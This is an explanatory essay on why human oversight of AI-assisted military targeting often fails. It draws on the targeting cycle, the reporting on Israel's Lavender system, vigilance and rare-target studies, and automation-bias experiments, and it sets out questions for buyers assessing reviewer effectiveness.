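# How human oversight of military AI fails, and the questions that test it

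## What human oversight of military AI is and what it needs in order to work

Human oversight of military AI means people watching what an AI system recommends or does in an armed operation and stepping in when it goes wrong. It covers both software that recommends targets and weapons that find and attack targets themselves. Armed forces and their suppliers present it as a safeguard. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarises an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Palantir, the main contractor for the American targeting platform Maven, says that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian news report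 that draws on Reuters.

These assurances establish that a person takes part, but not that the person could notice a mistake and prevent its consequences. Manson herself adds that the process behind the commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in any high-risk field, defines oversight as a task that somebody holds deliberately, monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. A nominal approval, which is recorded but not based on an independent look at the evidence, contributes nothing by that standard.

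The reviewer is the person whose approval or veto should control the system's output, whatever their rank or job title. In practice, several people review a single attack.

### One attack decision from start to finish

Armed forces call the process targeting, and each describes it a little differently in its doctrine. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and the process often returns to an earlier one. The warehouse in the following example is invented, but the uses of AI come from published accounts of existing or proposed systems.

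A drone films men unloading long crates from a truck at a warehouse, while satellites photograph the same district and listening stations pick up telephone calls. These sensors collect far more material than analysts can review. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone video from the Middle East, and by 2019 it held more than 4 million hours of this video (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). The platform now takes in more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. It draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. So from the very beginning, AI affects which objects an analyst looks at.

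**Target nomination.** A person or a system now proposes the warehouse for attack as a rocket store. AI systems can also nominate people. Blanchard and Bruun describe a method that flags an individual when data on that person's daily habits correlate with the habits of other suspects. Such a correlation can be statistically correct and still single out a civilian, such as a taxi driver, so an intelligence analyst should check the nomination against other evidence. Much depends on this stage. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

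**Legal and collateral-damage check.** International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Planners and legal advisers ask who lives beside the warehouse, and whether a smaller munition or a different hour would spare them. AI can map the surrounding infrastructure and help estimate the damage, and a component of Maven proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. If the map omits a school next door, even a good lawyer's assessment will be wrong.

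**Approval.** A commander with the necessary authority reads the file and approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information. The file is a summary of other people's summaries, some of which software wrote or ranked. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official has demonstrated how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow and presents the commander with options. Most public promises of human control refer to this step.

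**Strike.** Minutes or days may pass before the weapon lands. Crews look at the target again, and AI can help track it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given location. A crew that sees children walk into the warehouse yard may still be able to call off the attack. The veto window is the time between when a reviewer can first see a problem and when nobody can stop the action any longer.

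**Assessment.** Analysts compare images from before and after the strike, sometimes with software that detects damage, and record what the strike achieved. This review comes too late to help anyone in the warehouse, but it can show that the nomination was wrong so that the mistake is not repeated, provided the analysts ask what the building contained as well as whether it fell.

At least four people, then, could have objected: the intelligence analyst, the legal adviser, the commander and someone in the crew. They provided fewer than four separate safeguards if they all relied on the same map or label, because one error would have misled all of them.

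### Advice, autonomous action and the loop

This process involves two kinds of technology. An AI decision-support system analyses data and gives people recommendations, such as a ranked list of targets, but does not act itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues group these systems by whether they describe past data, make predictions or prescribe what to do. Many systems do more than one. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. It works from target profiles that people set in advance. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines.

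Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapon systems only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support systems can be used throughout the cycle. An autonomous weapon system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Oversight of decision-support systems therefore depends on whether people can challenge the output. With an autonomous weapon, much of the human judgement, including the legal assessment, comes before activation, so the user must consider whether it will still hold if, for example, the street has filled with people an hour later.

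A human reviewer is "in the loop" if the system acts only after they approve, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. If the reviewer does nothing, for example because they have fainted, an attack goes ahead only when they are on the loop.

The same weapon can put its operator in the loop or on the loop. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator is in the loop and engages targets that the system has detected and selected. It also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself and the operator is at best on the loop, and only while a command to halt still works. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a product's category what role the operator will have. That depends on the settings, the rules of engagement and the connection to a weapon, all of which can change after purchase.

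A system built to advise can also move towards autonomy without any change of equipment. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, over other available evidence) can turn a decision-support system into a de facto autonomous weapon system whose operator passively approves what it recommends. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly conclude from research on weapons with autonomous functions that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement. The term "in the loop" describes a person's place in a procedure, not how much they know or how long they have to decide.

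### What a reviewer needs

Human oversight is better described by what the person can do. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a University of Southern Denmark toolkit that draws on the experience of 49 specialists, calls this capacity human agency and defines it by three elements. The person must be able to understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in the relevant setting, deliberate and decide on suitable action in good time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used.

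The definition joins its conditions with "and," so all of them must be met. An officer who understands the warehouse nomination and has all afternoon to consider it still lacks agency if the strike will proceed regardless of the answer. The definition also covers designers, testers and purchasers, and the toolkit sets out practices for each stage of a system's life, including procurement. One contributor explained that if nobody exercises agency earlier, "at the use stage, it might be too late." For example, a designer who leaves the age of the imagery off the screen limits what a commander can understand a year later.

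Gaube and colleagues divide the task more finely. They identify three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. Suppose the warehouse footage is nine days old. The date may be missing from the file. It may appear in small grey type under the image, where the reviewer could easily overlook it, and this is the only one of the three problems that a bigger font would fix. Or the reviewer may notice the date but not consider that the crates may have left since then.

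For intervention, the framework separates the overseer's capability from the feasibility of intervening. Capability depends on the person and the post. It consists of authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with colleagues, and willingness, which includes how responsible the person feels. Feasibility depends on whether circumstances allow an action that would deal with the risk at that moment, and on how much effort, time and disruption it would involve. A colonel with full authority to cancel a strike has the capability, but cancelling is not feasible if the aircraft is out of radio contact. A junior operator beside a working abort button may have a feasible way to intervene but lack the capability. Training, the remedy organisations find easiest to buy, does not help either of them much.

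The framework came out of a research seminar, and its template was tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The paper reports no military trial and no measurement of how much harm the template prevents. The framework is best treated as an ordered list of things that must go right, supported by decades of research on automation.

Together the two accounts yield five requirements for a reviewer:

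- **Information** that bears on this particular case, including its age, its gaps and some evidence that does not come from the system under review.
- **Time** to examine the case and decide, after subtracting whatever the reviewer spends on other cases.
- **Authority** to refuse, in practice as well as on paper, without first persuading a superior who wants the strike.
- **A working means to stop** the action, such as a withheld approval, an abort command or a radio link that functions under jamming.
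- **A defined responsibility**, so that a named person knows which errors to look for and what to do on finding one.

Neither work presents the list in this form. Information, time and effective action come fairly directly from the AutoPractices elements, and the distinction between capability and feasibility explains why authority and a means to stop need separate entries. Responsibility comes from Gaube and colleagues, who insist that organisations assign oversight explicitly. Filling in their template for the hiring case exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. An analyst and a legal adviser can likewise each leave the other to check the identity of a man in a photograph.

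### The arithmetic of stopping an error

These requirements work as a chain, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly a chain loses strength. For a wrong nomination to end without an attack, four things have to happen:

*chance that an error is stopped = chance that someone examines it × chance that they recognise it if they examine it × chance that the objection takes effect if they recognise it × chance that it takes effect in time*

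Each chance after the first applies only to the cases that survived the previous step, so multiplying the chances is valid even if they influence one another. A nomination can be "wrong" even when the system identifies the target correctly. If the system locates a fighter who is sitting in a crowded clinic, for example, the nomination should still be stopped.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers examine half of all nominations and recognise 60 percent of the errors they examine, 80 percent of their objections are upheld, and 70 percent of those take effect in time.

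*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168*

Out of 100 wrong nominations, reviewers examine 50 and recognise the error in 30. Their objections take effect in 24 cases, about 17 of them in time. The other 83 attacks go ahead, although none of the four figures seems scandalous by itself.

Ordering reviewers to examine every case raises the first factor to 1 and the result to 0.336, so they stop about 34 of 100 errors and two thirds still get through. Even this assumes that the other factors stay the same, which is optimistic because the same staff now have half as long for each file. If recognition drops from 0.6 to 0.4 as a result, they stop about 22, and most of the improvement is lost. Adding a second reviewer with the original figures would raise the total from 17 to about 31, but only if the two err independently, which they do not if they read the same faulty summary.

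The product can never exceed its smallest factor. If a reviewer has no power to refuse, the product is zero, however expert the reviewer is. Even with every factor at 0.9, about 34 of 100 errors would still pass.

The factors depend on whether the reviewer is in the loop or on it. The formula assumes that unexamined nominations go ahead, as they do by design when the reviewer is on the loop. When the reviewer is in the loop, they go ahead only if the reviewer approves them unread. A reviewer who refused to do that would stop all the unexamined errors, but also all the unexamined correct nominations. The last factor is close to 1 while the action still needs the reviewer's approval. It falls when the problem appears after approval, as with the children in the yard, or when the system acts by default.

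### The cost of rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers also reject correct outputs, which the formula leaves out. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify intervening. A reviewer who demands less evidence before objecting will catch more errors but also reject more correct nominations, up to the extreme of catching every error by rejecting everything.

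To see how much this can matter, suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that reviewers examine half of the wrong ones and half of the correct ones. As before, they recognise 30 of the 50 errors. They also mistake 10 percent of the 450 correct nominations, or 45, for errors. These reviewers judge the large majority of files correctly, but 45 of their 75 objections are mistaken because there are so many more correct nominations than wrong ones. If objections have the same chances as before of taking effect in time, the unit prevents about 17 wrong attacks and loses about 25 correct ones. If it examines every nomination, those figures double to about 34 and 50.

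The harm from rejecting a correct nomination depends on the operation. A planner can usually nominate a rejected warehouse again the next day with better evidence, but deaths from a wrongful strike are irreversible, so the planner may gladly accept many mistaken refusals to avoid one such strike. An air-defence crew that wrongly refuses to engage an incoming missile may lose the people it was protecting. Mistaken objections can also weaken review over time. A commander who notices that three in five objections were mistaken has a reason to overrule the next one, and a reviewer who is repeatedly overruled has a reason to stop objecting. Better information lets reviewers catch more errors without rejecting more correct nominations, but pressure to object more often does not.

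Responsibility affects all four factors in the formula through incentives of this kind, though it is not a factor itself. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. A reviewer under such a target will examine less and hesitate to raise doubts. The table shows which factor each failure of oversight mainly lowers.

| Failure | Factor it lowers | How it does so |
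|---|---|---|
| Approving without review | Examination | The reviewer records an approval without looking at the evidence. |
| Treating recommendations as commands | Recognition | The reviewer trusts the output over evidence that contradicts it. |
| Too many decisions, too little time | Examination and recognition | Some files get no attention, and the rest get too little. |
| Missing, stale or misleading information | Recognition | The error does not show in what the reviewer sees. |
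| No authority or means to refuse | Objection takes effect | A superior overrules the objection, or no working control exists. |
| Intervening too late | Takes effect in time | The veto window closes before the objection reaches the weapon. |
| Responsibility on the wrong person or on nobody | All four, through incentives | People gain nothing by looking, objecting or acting quickly. |

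## Approval given without review

A reviewer can have a complete file, enough time to read it and the power to refuse, and still approve the nomination without reading the file. The record then shows a human decision, but the chance that someone examined the nomination is close to zero. That chance is the first factor in the formula for stopping an error. Some reviewers skip the file out of laziness, but conscientious reviewers also gradually stop reading, especially when the system is usually right.

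### How a check shrinks to a click

Suppose an analyst reviews the buildings that a new system nominates as targets. In her first week she opens the satellite images, reads the intercepted calls and looks for a second source. Nineteen nominations in twenty hold up, so most of her checks end in the approval she could have given at the start. One busy afternoon she skips the second source and sees no harm from it. She could not have seen a mistake anyway, because a collapsed building looks much the same whether or not it held rockets. Her unit counts completed files, and a colleague who reads less completes more. After some months she just presses "approve", the only step the software requires.

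A reviewer who skips a check always saves time and only occasionally causes harm, usually to someone she will never meet, and telling her to be careful doesn't change that.

Mikey Dickerson, in an opinion piece for Military Times, compares approval roles of this kind with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with poorly explained error messages, and operators pressed P to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. Because the halts rarely meant anything, operators came to press P out of habit. Six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. Dickerson concludes that a person whose only function is to approve is a design failure, not a safeguard. The case supports his point about habit, but because the messages did not explain the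 fault, a more attentive operator might also have pressed P.

### Experiments on vigilance and rare targets

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. To find out, Norman Mackworth had people sit alone for two hours and watch a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

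This task resembles the job of an operator on the loop, who watches a system that mostly needs no help. A reviewer in the loop has to give an answer on every file, which is closer to screening luggage. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The search itself was no harder when tools were rare, but people who seldom find anything learn to answer "nothing there" sooner.

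Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let participants take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later repeated this with harder pictures and still found many misses. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it only helps a reviewer who realizes the answer was wrong.

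Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so the most useful evidence comes from hospital radiologists, who are trained specialists and know the harm a missed cancer can do. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

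All of these tasks are visual, whereas much of a target file consists of text, phone records and other people's judgements, so the percentages don't carry over to targeting. The trend probably does. As developers make a system more accurate, its reviewers become more likely to miss each remaining error, though the total number of missed errors may still fall. In the tool search, when targets went from one in ten pictures to one in a hundred, misses fell from 16 to 3 per thousand pictures, although the share of targets missed nearly doubled. A more accurate system can therefore be safer overall while its human check gets worse, and a buyer would be wrong to credit the human check for the improvement.

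### Bainbridge on the task left to people

The classic account of why this keeps happening is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators. Designers regard people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to monitor whether the automation is working properly.

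Bainbridge makes three arguments against this arrangement. People watch poorly when little happens, and she cites Mackworth's work for a limit of about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they do not practise, yet they must take over in abnormal conditions, which need more skill than usual. Finally, if designers chose the computer because it decides faster or weighs more data than a person can, the operator cannot check its decision by redoing the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

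The third point bears most directly on target nomination, where software may combine hundreds of details about a person. But checking a nomination can be much easier than producing it. Even if it takes a computer to find one man among two million people, an analyst with access to recent calls can check whether he still carries the phone that led to him. The reviewer's task becomes impossible in Bainbridge's sense when the reviewer has only the output to judge it by. She proposed remedies that did not require giving up automation, including regular practice at the manual task and displays that help the operator follow what the system is doing.

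### The Lavender case

The best-known allegation of nominal approval in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *'Lavender'*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generates targets.

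According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets. In earlier wars, an officer who wanted someone killed at home had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank, establish the address and know when the person was there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen senior commanders, but after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank. Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

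About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified their affiliation correctly in 90 percent of cases. The officers said the army then authorised sweeping use of the list, with no requirement to look at the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, mainly to make sure that the person was a man, which he could tell from a voice. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human". His unit had checked more at first but stopped doing so once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

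This check can stop only one kind of error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Each of these men would pass the check, however long the reviewer listened to his voice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. B.'s check took four times as long and could not catch these mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that a minimum decision time is enough.

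The army reportedly relied on the 90 percent accuracy figure for more than it could support. If the sample contained 300 people, a fair estimate of Lavender's accuracy at that time would be about 87 to 93 percent, allowing for sampling error. But the estimate could not show which of the next hundred people Lavender had wrongly marked. It also applied only to one threshold and one definition of a militant. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran out, and that under broader definitions the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. The error rate may then have been well above 10 percent.

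Errors were also too common, at one in ten, for their rarity to explain much here. According to the officers, the check shrank because commanders had decided that checking junior targets was not worth the effort. One officer defended this choice by saying that war leaves no time to investigate everyone, so the army accepts the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that come with it. B.'s own figures suggest that the checks took up little of his day, since even a hundred would take just over half an hour.

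Each strike still needed an assessment of expected civilian deaths, which should have been a further safeguard. Two officers said that for junior militants the military had replaced case-by-case weighing with a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths, though the allowance changed over time.

In its reply to the magazine, the Israeli military denied that it used AI to incriminate people and that any such kill list existed. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) sets out the military's position at length. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. It says that a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander,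 who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike. The military also says that its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each strike and forbid assessment by category.

Much of the military's statement concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts partly compatible and says the open question is whether anyone did further analysis between the machine's initial output and the strike. The statement gives no figures that would settle this, such as how many people analysts rejected or how long they took.

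Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That is evidence about what reviewers received, but not much evidence about how closely they examined it. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, reported a debate among senior Israeli officers over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The debate concerned the AI programme as a whole, so it lends some support to the worry about inadequate review but does not confirm the 20-second check.

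In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented testimony from 24 soldiers and intelligence officers. The film is not a separate investigation, because it builds on reporting published between 2023 and 2025 (Associated Press, *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, 2026) and one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, was behind the Lavender investigation (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation*, 2026). An Israeli military spokesman called the claims in the promotional material false and asked to see the whole film so that the military could answer each one (Jewish News, *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel*).

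The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In netzpolitik.org's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak says that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Such software learns from confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and from many people whose status is unconfirmed. If he is right, the training data need not have included anyone known to be a civilian, which would make a reviewer's evidence from outside the system more important. However, his account of the underlying data relies on journalists' work, so the interview does not independently verify their reports.

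The original witnesses are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify them. The error rate of one in ten comes from their account of an internal check, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody independent audited it. Multiplying that rate by 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, but this assumes the rate was constant. It is also not a count of deaths, because the number of marked people the military attacked is unknown. The officers also disagree about timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, which is about when others say the automatic use of the list began. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access can seldom identify exactly what role such a system played in a particular attack.

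Military records might not settle the matter either. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, an openly partisan Turkish report, relays a claim by +972 that when someone was marked as a militant and killed, the army recorded the death as a militant's. This second-hand claim needs confirmation, but if it is true, every wrongful approval would appear in the records as a success.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

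Suppose that a supplier reports that reviewers approve 99 percent of a system's nominations. A critic sees a rubber stamp and the supplier sees an excellent product, and the number fits both. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

*approval rate = 1 − (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that reviewers reject) − (share that are correct × share of those that reviewers reject)*

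One number cannot determine three unknowns. The table gives invented results for 1,000 nominations.

| System and reviewers | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Approval rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, reviewers catch every error | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Weaker system, check catches one type of error | 100 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 90 |
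| Weaker system, reviewers reject 1% at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99% | 99 |
| Weaker system, reviewers reject 10% at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90 |

The last row shows the risk of setting a quota for refusals. Those reviewers look far more independent than the ones in the first row, but they rejected a tenth of the cases arbitrarily.

An approval rate becomes informative once somebody measures the error rate separately. If specialists re-examine a random sample of nominations and find that 10 percent are wrong, then reviewers who approve 99 percent catch at most one error in ten, even if every refusal is justified. The specialists need evidence that the system did not produce, or they will repeat its mistakes. A direct test is to place known mistakes, or seeded errors, among ordinary outputs and count how many the reviewers reject. Computer logs can show that a reviewer never opened the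 evidence, but they can't show that a reviewer who opened it read it.

### Assessment questions

**What must the reviewer examine that the system did not supply?** The buyer should read the written procedure and have an observer record what reviewers open as they handle real or replayed files. The buyer should then compare what reviewers examine with the system's known errors. If most errors come from phones changing hands, reviewers need recent evidence from a separate source of who has the phone. An answer of "nothing" is disqualifying, and so is a check that the system's most common errors would pass, such as the check for a male voice in B.'s account.

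**What share of known errors do reviewers catch?** The supplier or the armed force should provide results from a test in which errors were seeded into reviewers' normal work about as rarely as real ones occur, since the radiologists did much better when half their cases had cancer. The results must include the share of correct outputs that reviewers rejected. A buyer should halt the purchase if nobody has measured the catch rate, if the supplier offers an approval rate instead, or if reviewers reject wrong outputs no more often than correct ones, which means their review is no better than chance. The buyer should set the lowest acceptable catch rate before seeing the results.

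**What reasons are recorded with each approval, beyond a click?** Someone outside the unit should read a random sample of approval records and try to tell from each one what evidence the reviewer relied on and what could have changed the decision. Written reasons are weaker evidence of review than caught errors. Bainbridge observed that requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can paste in a sentence with as little attention. A record with only a name and a time is disqualifying, as are reasons that the software filled in or that recur word for word across unrelated targets.

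## Recommendations treated as commands

Some reviewers read the whole file carefully but follow the recommendation whatever the file contains. An observer would find no step missing from such a review. When there is an error, the reviewer either examines it without recognising it or recognises it and lets it pass.

Reviewers can miss an error in plain view because they trust the machine's answer over the other evidence, which is a psychological problem. They can also recognise an error and let it pass because their organisation makes it much harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. A course on the limits of AI may help the trusting reviewer, but it does nothing for one who already doubts the recommendation and knows that rejecting it will have consequences.

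### How an answer displaces the evidence

Suppose a system labels a van as a rocket launcher with 92 percent confidence. The analyst reads the label before looking at the photograph, which shows a long object under a tarpaulin on the van's roof. She asks whether the object could be a launch rail, when without the label she would have asked what it was. It could be a launch rail, but it could also be a ladder, which nothing prompts her to consider.

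Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from the first answer they receive and adjust it too little. The confidence score strengthens the anchor because 92 percent looks like a measurement, whatever it measures. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that operators also verify less when a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation. If the label is based on the van's shape, a phone signal and a travel pattern, the analyst sees only one conclusion and cannot tell which of the three is weak.

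Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a van that the software wrongly marked as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by overlooking an ambulance parked beside the van because the software didn't mark it. Checking only the system's outputs guards mainly against errors of commission, since an omission leaves no output to check.

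### Students, pilots and a cruise missile

In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Eighty student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its recommendations even when the flight instruments contradicted them. Students with only the instruments did far better on those events.

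*Automation*, a NASA report from the same line of research, compares how people performed on identical events with and without an aid. It attributes the omissions to the aid's presence, because people without one did not show the same complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, so removing it would have meant losing that benefit.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots similar opportunities for error in simulated flights. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who asks a reviewer what he checked before a strike could likewise get a sincere but false answer. In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong computer suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate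 in reading mammograms.

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), a paper on military decision aids, the engineer Mary Cummings warned that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgency can make this worse. Researchers designing controls for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can change targets in flight, tested the effect on 64 engineering students. Each student chose a missile for a new target from a printed table, once with the computer's ranked suggestions and once without. Half also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

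The computer's suggestions, right or wrong, made the students faster. But the students chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the computer's first choice was wrong, even though they had trained for an hour and a half, passed a quiz on reading the table and received the information that should have corrected them.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, a preprint of a 2024 journal article) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

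Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of cases. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate amount after 25 percent, and those with the most after 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching measures reliance, which includes taking good advice. The average participant got 53 percent right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and taking advice can be sensible for somebody that unsure.

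Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent, but these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in it.

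Kahn and her colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. But the cadets had also chosen to apply to a military academy and been admitted, and they took the test in 2025. The civilians took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

The cadets changed their minds in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, because the cadets responded to evidence of quality. The result looks less reassuring than the cadets' overall record, however, because chance decided whether the advice in the experiment was right. A supplier's description nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their minds, even though it carried no information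 about accuracy.

### The Wharton study and its time limit

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 volunteers, in a laboratory and online. The volunteers worked on short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most volunteers could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

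In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. The 80 percent figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have made the same mistake alone. Volunteers with a chatbot set to give wrong answers got 69 percent of the puzzles wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it, compared with 54 percent for volunteers without a chatbot. The wrong advice added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, although half its answers were wrong.

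The second experiment gave some volunteers 30 seconds per puzzle. In the Stanford Daily opinion piece *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that the limit about tripled the odds that a user would give in to a wrong AI instead of overruling it. The paper on the experiment does report an odds ratio of 3.19, but that figure is easy to misread. Volunteers who consulted the chatbot under the time limit followed 72 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 75 percent for those without a limit.

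The odds of following wrong advice rather than successfully overriding it tripled, from roughly 4:1 to 13:1, because fewer people who rejected the wrong answer found the right one. In the data from all three experiments, the limit reduced successful overrides from about 18 to 6 percent of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot. Failed overrides, in which the person rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly, rose from about 6 to 14 percent. The share who followed the advice rose only from about 76 to 80 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.03, almost no effect, to 9.88.

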